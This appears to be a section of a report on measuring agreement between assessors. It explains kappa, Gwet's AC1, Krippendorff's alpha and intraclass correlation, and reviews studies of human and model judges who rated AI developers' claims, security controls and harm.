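Sometimes the totals reveal a problem. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed two neurologists' separate reviews of the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg. One classified 84 patients as certain to have multiple sclerosis and the other only 44. The two neurologists put 43% of the patients in the same one of four categories. When one assessor is consistently stricter, a clearer definition of each category may help. When the totals match but the ratings of individual claims differ, as in the invented audit, the assessors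 need to go through those claims to find out why.

### When nearly all the ratings are the same

Kappa can be very low even when assessors almost always agree, if they put nearly every claim in the same category. This is likely with verifiability. For example, the public can check hardly any of a company's claims about the security of its model weights. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), skewed ratings are common in safety evaluation generally.

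In each of the three invented cases below, two assessors say whether the public could check each of 50 claims, and they agree on 46.

| Both say no | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both say yes | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 45 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 92% | −0.04 | 0.91 |

In the bottom row, each assessor says no to 96% of the claims. They would agree on 0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% of the claims by chance, slightly more than the 92% they actually agreed on, so kappa is just below zero.

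The last column shows Gwet's AC1, which uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of claims that the assessors put in one of them. In the bottom row, q is 0.04, so chance agreement is 7.7% and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) = 0.91. With more categories, the estimate is the sum of q(1 − q) across all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one. In the earlier example with three categories, where the ratings were fairly evenly spread, AC1 is 0.50, close to the kappa of 0.48.

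Which figure is more useful depends on what the ratings are for. If someone only wants to know roughly how much of a disclosure the public can check, both assessors put it at about 4%. But a newspaper might want a list of claims that its reporters could test. In the bottom row, each assessor would list two claims, with none in common. The kappa of −0.04 shows this disagreement well, while an AC1 of 0.91 would be badly misleading. However, a single shared "yes" raises kappa to 0.29, so kappa can depend heavily on one or two claims.

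Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, found the same weakness in AC1 with simulated records of seizures in newborn babies. AC1 stayed above 0.9 even when a simulated rater failed to correctly identify any seizures, while kappa fell to about zero. They say this happens once moments without seizures outnumber moments with them by more than about 10 to 1. Applying the AC1 formula to their set-up suggests a threshold of about 21 to 1 instead, but their main conclusion still holds that AC1 may be unsuitable as the only measure when ratings are very skewed.

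Kappa is uninformative when an assessor gives every item the same rating. If only one assessor says no to everything, kappa is exactly 0 however often the other agrees, which is why *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports values of 0.000. If both say no to everything, chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides by zero. This happened in part of *Whose Safety?* (2026), where two models labelled research papers that all had the same label by design. The study reports raw agreement and AC1 for those papers instead. It is safest to publish the full table of ratings along with raw agreement, kappa and AC1, so that readers can see where the disagreements are.

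### A model judge that rated everything twice

Tempest-Walters provides a real example of skewed ratings from a related task. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists each wrote treatment plans for the same 19 fictional rheumatology patients, making 57 plans in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each plan as high, medium or low in several respects, then rated them all again with the same instructions.

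One rating was the risk level, or how serious the harm could be if somebody followed the plan and it was wrong. Tempest-Walters reports that the model gave 88% of the plans the same risk level both times, but weighted kappa was only 0.16. Another rating, evidential alignment, measured how well the evidence in a medical guideline supported the plan's factual claims. The model gave the same rating both times for 81% of the plans, yet weighted kappa was 0.74.

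The model rated the risk as high for 52 of the 57 plans, so chance agreement on risk was very high. It spread its ratings of the evidence much more evenly, giving the top rating to only about 39% of the plans. Tempest-Walters attributes the low kappa for risk to the skew in the risk ratings, and expects the risk rating to be more useful for a mixture of serious and minor cases.

The skew explains much of the gap between the two kappas, but the model also seems to have been inconsistent about which plans were exceptions. An agreement of 88% means that seven risk ratings changed between runs. If the model used only two of the three risk levels, and the 52 high ratings came from one of the two runs, the published figures fit only one pattern, in which the model rated five plans as less risky in one run and four in the other, with only one plan in both groups. Anyone using these ratings to find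 the less risky plans would then have got a largely different list from each run.

Both results come from one model rating the same plans twice, so they measure how repeatable its ratings are. They don't show whether a second assessor, human or model, would give the same ratings. A model that misapplies the instructions in the same way each time could still get a perfect score.

### Several assessors and numerical scores

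Cohen's kappa works only for two assessors who have both rated every claim. Suppose instead that five assessors share 300 claims, and each rates 120 of them so that every claim gets two ratings. Krippendorff's alpha suits this arrangement because it allows any number of assessors and copes with missing ratings. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

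In the worked example, the assessors disagreed on 34% of the 50 claims. Their 100 ratings were 38 "not", 40 "partly" and 22 "directly". Two ratings drawn at random from the 100 would differ 65.4% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.34 / 0.654, or 0.48. Alpha differs slightly from kappa (0.480 and 0.475 here) because it pools the two assessors' ratings before estimating chance disagreement, although James describes the two measures as equivalent for two assessors with complete ratings in unordered categories.

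Alpha can also count larger disagreements more heavily, so it suits ordered scales such as the illustrative 0 to 4 scale for verifiability.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores, such as estimates of how many hours a check would take. It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the claims. For a single assessor, the version that tests absolute agreement is:

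ICC = variance between claims / (variance between claims + variance between assessors + leftover variance)

Suppose that one assessor estimates 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours for four claims, and another estimates 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation between their estimates is 1, although they never gave the same number for the same claim. The variance between claims is 1.67, the variance between assessors is 0.5 and there is no residual variance, so the ICC is 1.67 / 2.17 = 0.77. Tempest-Walters counts 0.75 or more as good. An ICC can therefore count as good even when exact agreement is zero, which is another reason to publish the raw ratings.

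The analyst also has to say which kind of ICC is being reported. In James's notation, the one above is ICC(2,1), which treats the assessors as a sample from a larger group. It fits when other people will do the rating in future. ICC(3,1) covers only these assessors and ignores any consistent difference in strictness, so in this example it would be 1. Other versions measure the reliability of several assessors' average score, which is higher than the reliability of one person's score. If the ICC for a single assessor were 0.5, the average of four assessors would have an ICC of 0.8. Quoting the 0.8 would be misleading if only one person will rate each claim.

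The ICC assumes that the points on a scale are evenly spaced, which is reasonable for hours but doubtful for the verifiability scale. Weighted kappa or the ordered form of alpha is a better choice for that scale, although choosing the weights still requires judging how serious each disagreement is.

### Words such as "moderate" and "substantial"

Many papers describe kappa values in words, usually with labels from Landis and Koch, who called agreement slight for values up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. They introduced the labels to help discuss data on multiple sclerosis and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", and no experiment showed that ratings become fit for some purpose at 0.61.

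In the worked example, a kappa of 0.48 counts as moderate, but its interval from 0.27 to 0.68 runs from fair to substantial. The label can also depend on the choice of formula. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. For one pair and one disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, so the same diagnoses would be "moderate" by one measure and "substantial" by the other. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1, because AC1 values aren't comparable with kappa values.

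How much agreement is enough depends on how the ratings will be used, as the University of York's teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out. A kappa of 0.48 might be acceptable for deciding which claims an auditor should look at first, because a mistake would only waste some of the auditor's time, but it would be a poor basis for fining a company over a single claim. Whoever commissions the ratings should set the minimum kappa in advance, and could require the lower end of the interval to exceed it, a stricter test that Tempest-Walters proposes for high-risk cases.

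### Why assessors can agree and be wrong

Assessors can agree on a rating that is wrong. Suppose a developer writes that it has published the prompts for a safety test, and two assessors both rate the result as directly checkable without opening the link to the prompts. If the link is dead, both ratings are wrong.

A bad scale can produce high agreement too. If the instructions said to count any claim with a number in it as checkable, almost everyone would give the same ratings, but they would also rate "our model is 100% aligned with human values" as checkable. James argues more generally that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material.

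Afrasyab tested whether doctors agree with AI models' unanimous judgments. The study removed part of the patient's last message from medical conversations, then asked four models from different companies whether an AI system's answer dealt appropriately with the missing information. In a sample of 50 answers, all four models approved of 31. Two clinicians, working independently and without seeing the models' verdicts, approved of 74% and 84% of those 31. The exact error rate is uncertain because the clinicians differed, but the models' unanimous approval didn't guarantee that a doctor would agree.

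The treatment plans show a similar problem. On evidential alignment, Gemini gave GPT-4's plans a slightly higher average than the specialists' plans (2.11 against 1.95 out of 3). It marked each plan against a single guideline, so it could count a true statement as unsupported if the evidence was published elsewhere. Rating the plans a third time wouldn't have revealed this problem. Tempest-Walters accepts that the scores measure how well a plan matches the guideline, which may differ from how good the treatment is.

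Unlike some ratings, verifiability ratings can be tested by attempting the checks. Researchers could write a realistic disclosure for an invented product, make some of its claims false, and give testers the access that the assessors had assumed when rating the claims. If the testers missed most of the false claims that the assessors had rated as directly checkable, those ratings would be wrong, even if the assessors had agreed closely.

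## What studies of assessor agreement have found

The most direct evidence would come from several assessors rating how checkable the same claims by AI developers are. Some audits of published claims provide part of this evidence. The White House study and the Foundation Model Transparency Index each had two scorers per item, but they scored disclosure, and the published averages use the scores that the two scorers later agreed on. Chaudhury and Mahule graded individual claims, but their abstracts don't give the number of graders.

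Studies of related tasks give some idea of how consistently assessors might rate the verifiability of a developer's claim, though none of the tasks is the same. In these studies, people scored the evidence for security controls, checked sentences against a list of facts, or rated harm, and language models decided whether they had seen enough to give a rating.

### Safeguards that are described but not shown

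In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two people score security controls in open-source AI software. These controls included limits on how many requests a user can send and published checksums, which let users confirm that a downloaded model is genuine. The assessors scored each control from 0, if they couldn't find it in the public files, to 3, if it was strong. Both worked from the same frozen copies of the software, with a list of the files that counted as evidence for each control.

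In one study, assessors scored 15 controls in each of two programs for running AI models, KServe and vLLM. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) and came within one level of each other in 29 (96.7%). Unweighted kappa was 0.41, rising to 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. With only 30 cases, the 95% interval for unweighted kappa is wide, from about 0.15 to 0.67.

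The 96.7% rate of agreement within one level is less impressive than it sounds, because the two assessors would have reached about 68% even if their scores had been unrelated, provided each used the four levels as often as they actually did. A one-level difference can also matter a great deal. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor scored the control 0 while the other found at least some evidence of it. Half of the 18 exact agreements were on controls that both scored 0. Of the 21 controls for which at least one assessor found evidence, only nine received the same score from both.

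Most of the disagreements were about controls that the documentation described but for which there was no separate evidence to inspect. For example, a project's documents may say that its developers scan the code for known flaws, but its files contain no sign of an automatic scan that would stop a faulty release. Assessors then differ on whether the description alone earns any credit. The only two-level gap was on scanning for flaws in KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2.

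This is the most useful result for anyone rating claims about safeguards, because system cards consist largely of descriptions. Assessors who haven't agreed how much weight to give a description will probably disagree about many of a card's claims.

Huang and colleagues think that differences of one level are unlikely to have much effect on their final results, which rate how feasible various attacks are. Their rules give some reason to doubt this. An attack gets the highest feasibility rating if any core defence scores 0, so lowering a single score from 1 to 0 can change the result.

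After scoring, both assessors reviewed the evidence again and were supposed to use the lower score wherever it was still ambiguous. But the scores the paper uses for the two programs match the first assessor's in all 30 cases, including five where the second assessor had scored lower, so it is unclear what this review changed.

### A narrow question and the answer "unclear"

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested whether people agree when the question is narrow. The test was part of a check on software that screens language models' explanations of which credit cards would suit a customer. Three people with backgrounds in computer science each read 25 of the models' claims. Every claim appeared beside a box of names and numbers, and they judged whether it used only names and numbers in the box. The instructions included five worked examples and told them to be literal, to do no arithmetic and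 to answer "unclear" if a claim was too vague.

Even on this almost mechanical question, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was only 0.48. Two raters agreed fairly well with each other (kappa of 0.70), but the third agreed less with each of them (0.39 and 0.35).

Gupta left a claim out of the comparison between two raters if either had answered "unclear". On the remaining claims, pairs of raters agreed 74% of the time on average. Based on the published figures, agreement would fall to 67% if "unclear" counted as an answer. Leaving those answers out would be a more serious mistake in a study of verifiability, where "I can't tell" may be the correct finding.

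The raters also disagreed with the software, sometimes correctly. On four claims, all three raters accepted figures that the software had rejected, mainly because the software treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. On another claim, the software passed a phrase that wasn't in the box, because the model hadn't listed it for checking.

A second exercise required more judgement. The three people read 25 claims that the software had rejected for citing the wrong type of evidence, and said whether the evidence was a reasonable basis for each claim. Any two of them gave the same answer on 75% to 88% of the claims, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.19 because nearly all the answers were "no". One pair agreed on 88% of the claims but had a kappa of −0.06, because one person accepted two claims and the other accepted a different one.

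Raw agreement was therefore higher on the question that needed judgement, but kappa was higher on the mechanical one. The two samples differed too much for these figures to show which question people answer more consistently.

### When assessors see different evidence

Deciding whether there is enough evidence to rate something at all is closer to rating verifiability. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on that decision, but all its assessors were language models. A panel of three Claude models rated 30 publicly available AI agents (programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks) on up to 40 properties each, such as whether something will always stop a run that goes on too long.

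Each judge received a dossier of at most 90,000 characters of code and documentation, which typically covered 11 of the program's more than 100 files. Judges were instructed to abstain if the answer might be in a file they hadn't seen. A property counted as assessed only if at least two of the three judges gave an acceptable rating.

A new panel then judged the same dossiers. The table compares the results with those for 22 agents for which the panel and, in most cases, the dossier changed.

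| | Same dossier | Dossier usually different |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether a property could be assessed | Kappa 0.79 | Kappa 0.57 |
| The same, for properties that can hold down an agent's grade | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.29 |
| Agreement on ratings that both panels gave | Alpha 0.89 | Alpha 0.81 |
| Agents that got the same final grade | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |

The 11 matches out of 22 correspond to a kappa of 0.09, about the level expected by chance. The two comparisons cover different sets of agents, so the dossiers may not explain the whole difference. But a smaller experiment also suggests that the dossiers affect ratings. For nine agents, Naik and colleagues filled the dossier in a different order, starting with files that seemed to contain safeguards. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings but no final grades. Two panels that had read the same dossiers differed on only six of those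 54 ratings.

The ratings in the third row look stable even when the dossier changed, because alpha is calculated without the properties that a panel left unrated. About a quarter of the properties were unrated, and a missing rating could lower an agent's grade. Gupta's exclusion of "unclear" answers has the same weakness.

The main panel was missing 22 ratings that could have kept a grade lower. In every case, the judges who abstained named material that was in the agent's release but not in their dossier. In three cases, the material came after the point where the software had cut off the introductory file. The judges therefore abstained because Naik and colleagues hadn't shown them the material, not because the agents' developers hadn't published it. The same could happen to a person who reads only the first 50 pages of a long system card and reports that a claim can't be checked, when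 the test prompts are in an appendix.

These results are weak evidence of how closely people would agree. No human rated anything, and the judges came from one family of models, so they are likely to judge in similar ways. Each "assessor" in the first row of the table is also a panel of three judges, whose ratings normally vary less than a single judge's.

The judges were far less consistent on some properties than on others, even with the same evidence. The main panel's alpha was 0.85 across all properties, but only 0.22 for whether an agent reports its failures and 0.37 for whether it keeps untrusted text separate from its instructions. An agent received an adequate score for reporting failures if it raised, logged or returned its errors. Naik and colleagues now propose requiring that the caller or user learns what was and wasn't done. That criterion sounds easier to apply, but they have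 not yet tested it.

### How closely people agree about harm

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language models' replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then worked alone, scoring every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

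The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings was 0.27 across all eight qualities. It was 0.19 for how severe any harm could be, 0.16 for how likely harm was, and 0.09 for whether the model was clear about its own limits. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall figure only to 0.53.

A low intraclass correlation can mean that raters differ a lot, or that the things they are rating differ very little. Both seem to have happened here. Each psychiatrist's average score for severity was at least about 4 out of 5, so most replies scored near the same end of the scale and varied little. It is unclear whether that is the good or the bad end, because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats a high harm score as more harm. Across all the qualities, a typical rating was only about half a point from the average of the three psychiatrists'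 ratings. The gap was somewhat larger for replies about suicide (0.60) than for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (0.46).

Some of the disagreement, however, was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 on whether the model was clear about its limits. In an interview, this psychiatrist said that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Their average scores were 1.69 points apart, and averaging the two would produce a score that neither would defend.

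Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, in which agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that a single figure for agreement on verifiability could hide large differences between types of claim.

Agreement was little better when two reviewers rated harm from AI incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of a system that uses language models to classify reports of harm involving AI. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents, using only the raw reports. They rated the severity of ten types of harm for each incident, and the resulting 100 pairs of ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31. Kappa was 0.56 when they assigned each incident to a risk level under the EU's AI Act. The Act's definitions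 may have helped, but with ten incidents, one changed answer could move that figure a lot.

Eight language models then classified the same incidents, and MIT compared their answers with a consensus that the two reviewers had reached through discussion. On harm severity, several models agreed with the consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less often than expected by chance.

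This comparison favors the models. Suppose two reviewers agree on six of ten incidents and reach a consensus on the other four by adopting two ratings from each person. Each reviewer then matches the consensus on eight incidents, but a model has to match it on only six to equal the agreement between the two reviewers. Comparing a model with each reviewer's original ratings would be fairer.

### Whether verifiability is rated more consistently than risk

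The evidence doesn't settle whether people rate verifiability more or less consistently than risk. The table lists results for the tasks most similar to rating verifiability, and for rating harm or risk.

| Study | What the assessors rated | Assessors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Strength of 30 security controls, from public files | Two people | Weighted kappa 0.58 (linear) or 0.73 (quadratic) |
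| Gupta | Whether 25 claims used only listed names and numbers | Three people | Fleiss' kappa 0.48 |
| Naik and colleagues | Whether the evidence allowed a rating | Panels of three models | Kappa 0.79 with the same evidence |
| Jafari and colleagues | Severity of possible harm from 360 replies | Three people | Intraclass correlation 0.19 |
| MIT | Severity of harm in ten incidents | Two people | Weighted kappa 0.31 (quadratic) |
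| MIT | EU risk level of ten incidents | Two people | Weighted kappa 0.56 (quadratic) |

The fairest comparison is between the security controls (0.73) and the severity of incidents (0.31), since both figures come from two people and use quadratic weights. It suggests, but only weakly, that people agree more easily about evidence than about harm. The security ratings concern how strong a control is, which is different from whether a claim can be checked. Most incidents also probably caused no harm of most types, and such skewed ratings tend to lower kappa. Gupta's 0.48 further weakens the pattern, because it comes from a question about evidence but is lower than the 0.56 for the EU risk level.

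Assessors could agree more about verifiability than about harm, or less. They might agree more because, once they know who is checking a claim and with what access, most of what remains is a factual question about what that party could find out. Rating harm also involves deciding how bad different harms are, on which reasonable people differ. But assessors might agree less about verifiability because judging whether a check would catch a false claim takes technical knowledge, which they have to varying degrees. Two people with no special training may agree that a leaked medical record is serious but disagree about what a server log can show.

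To settle the question, the same people would have to rate the same claims on both scales, preferably in separate sessions. This is practical, since the VEX-Bench raters scored misleading articles for both checkability and harm.

### What might raise agreement

Giving all assessors the same evidence takes almost no effort and has the best support, although that support comes from AI models acting as judges. Assessors should also be able to ask for a missing document, and the answer should go to all of them.

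A fixed rule for grading evidence should also help assessors agree. In Naik and colleagues' method, judges must quote the text they rely on, and the rule treats a quotation from the documentation as weaker than one from the code, so judges don't decide the strength of evidence themselves. Software confirmed that 99% of the main panel's quotations existed where the judges said they did. Nobody has yet checked whether the quotations supported the ratings, so the rule removes only one source of disagreement.

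A similar rule for AI developers' claims could be to treat a description in a system card as only the developer's word unless it comes with something a reader can inspect. Huang and colleagues expect that clearer rules about such artefacts would improve agreement on their controls, but they have not tested this by having people rescore the controls under new rules.

Splitting a broad question into factual ones could also help. The psychiatrists who disagreed about how clear a model was about its limits would probably have agreed on whether the reply says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. They would still have disagreed about which of these a good reply needs, but readers could have seen where they differed. Before giving an overall score, an assessor of verifiability could likewise record whether the test prompts are public, whether the scoring rules are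 public and whether the tested version is still available. Gupta's results suggest that assessors might not agree perfectly even then.

It is hard to tell how much training helps. The psychiatrists did not agree closely after their 90-minute session, but there are no ratings from before the session to show whether it made any difference. Jafari and colleagues accept that longer training might have made the scores more alike, but think that differences in outlook would have remained. A proper test would measure agreement on one set of claims before the training and on a different, equally difficult set afterwards, because assessors who rated the same claims again could remember what the group had decided.

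MIT tried to improve its models' ratings by having Claude Opus 4.6 review the reasons the models gave for their EU risk levels, especially where those levels differed from the human consensus, and suggest clarifications to the instructions. With all five suggestions in place, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the agreement between the two reviewers on every classification. But MIT chose both the model and the wording based on results from the same ten incidents, so some of the improvement may be luck. It plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents to confirm that the tracker still performs well.

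The method would suit human assessors. They could rate a batch of claims, write a clarification for each common disagreement, and have new assessors try the revised instructions on fresh claims.

### Telling mistakes from reasoned disagreement

An assessor who rates a claim as uncheckable because they missed a link to the test data will normally correct the mistake when someone points to the link. Another assessor may give the same rating because they read the data and concluded that it covers too little of the claim. Pointing to the link won't change that rating, and treating it as an error would discard the assessor's judgment of the data.

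One of Gupta's three raters matched the software on only 71% of the claims in the second exercise, compared with 92% and 96% for the other two. Some of the claims compared two cards but cited only a record of the final totals. The software required a record of which card won each spending category, but this rater consistently accepted the totals as enough. Gupta calls this a looser but defensible standard and reports it as a finding.

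The pattern of scores can help to show whether assessors disagree because they apply different standards or because they read particular files differently. One psychiatrist scored higher than the strictest colleague in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, which suggests that they were applying different standards. For the security controls, the first assessor scored higher in five disagreements and the second in seven. Neither was clearly stricter, so those differences probably came from how each read particular files.

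Jafari and colleagues interviewed the assessors after all the ratings were complete. Such interviews can reveal the standard behind a set of scores, but people are also good at finding consistent reasons for decisions they have already made. A more convincing test would be to have each assessor write down a rule and then check whether it predicts their ratings of new items.

Researchers can also ask an assessor to rate some items again a few weeks later, without seeing the earlier scores. If the assessor often gives different answers, that inconsistency is enough to explain disagreement with other people. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from such inconsistency. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 repeated its answers 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so 69% of the time.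 A difference between Haiku 4.5 and a human reviewer could therefore easily disappear if the model were run again.

### Publishing the disagreement

If assessors still disagree after checking for mistakes, readers should see both ratings and the reasons for them. Suppose a developer of open-source software claims to scan every release for known security flaws. The public code contains the settings for such a scan, but there are no records of the results. Two assessors might give the following ratings, on the illustrative scale from 0 to 4, for how far an outside tester could check this claim.

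| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 |
| Reason | The settings would look the same if nobody ever ran the scan | A tester would notice if the settings left out part of the code |
| After a second look | No change | No change |
| What would raise the score | A public record of the scan for each release | The same |

Both assessors are right about what the settings can show, but they disagree about how much credit to give for catching only some of the ways the claim could be false. The last row shows that the developer could satisfy both of them by publishing the same records.

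The share of claims counted as checkable can also depend on the standard used. In a hypothetical audit of 50 claims, assessors might count 30 as checkable if they accept settings like these as sufficient evidence, and 18 if they require records. The audit should report both 60% and 36%, with the rule behind each, because an average of 48% would describe neither standard. When evidence is missing, a range is clearer. Naik and colleagues report a grade of "0 to 1" if an important property was not assessed, and mark a rating as contested when the judges' scores are more than one point apart. Reports should also keep human and model ratings in separate columns, since three copies of one model may agree for reasons that have little to do with the claim.

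When a decision needs a single score, a regulator could take the lower one, as Huang and colleagues do when the evidence stays ambiguous, so that a developer gains nothing from being unclear. But this also makes every careless low score the official one. Huang and colleagues' two assessors gave the 30 controls totals of 28 and 31 points. Taking the lower score in every disagreement would give 23, less than either assessor thought the evidence deserved, and adding a third assessor could lower the total further but never raise it.
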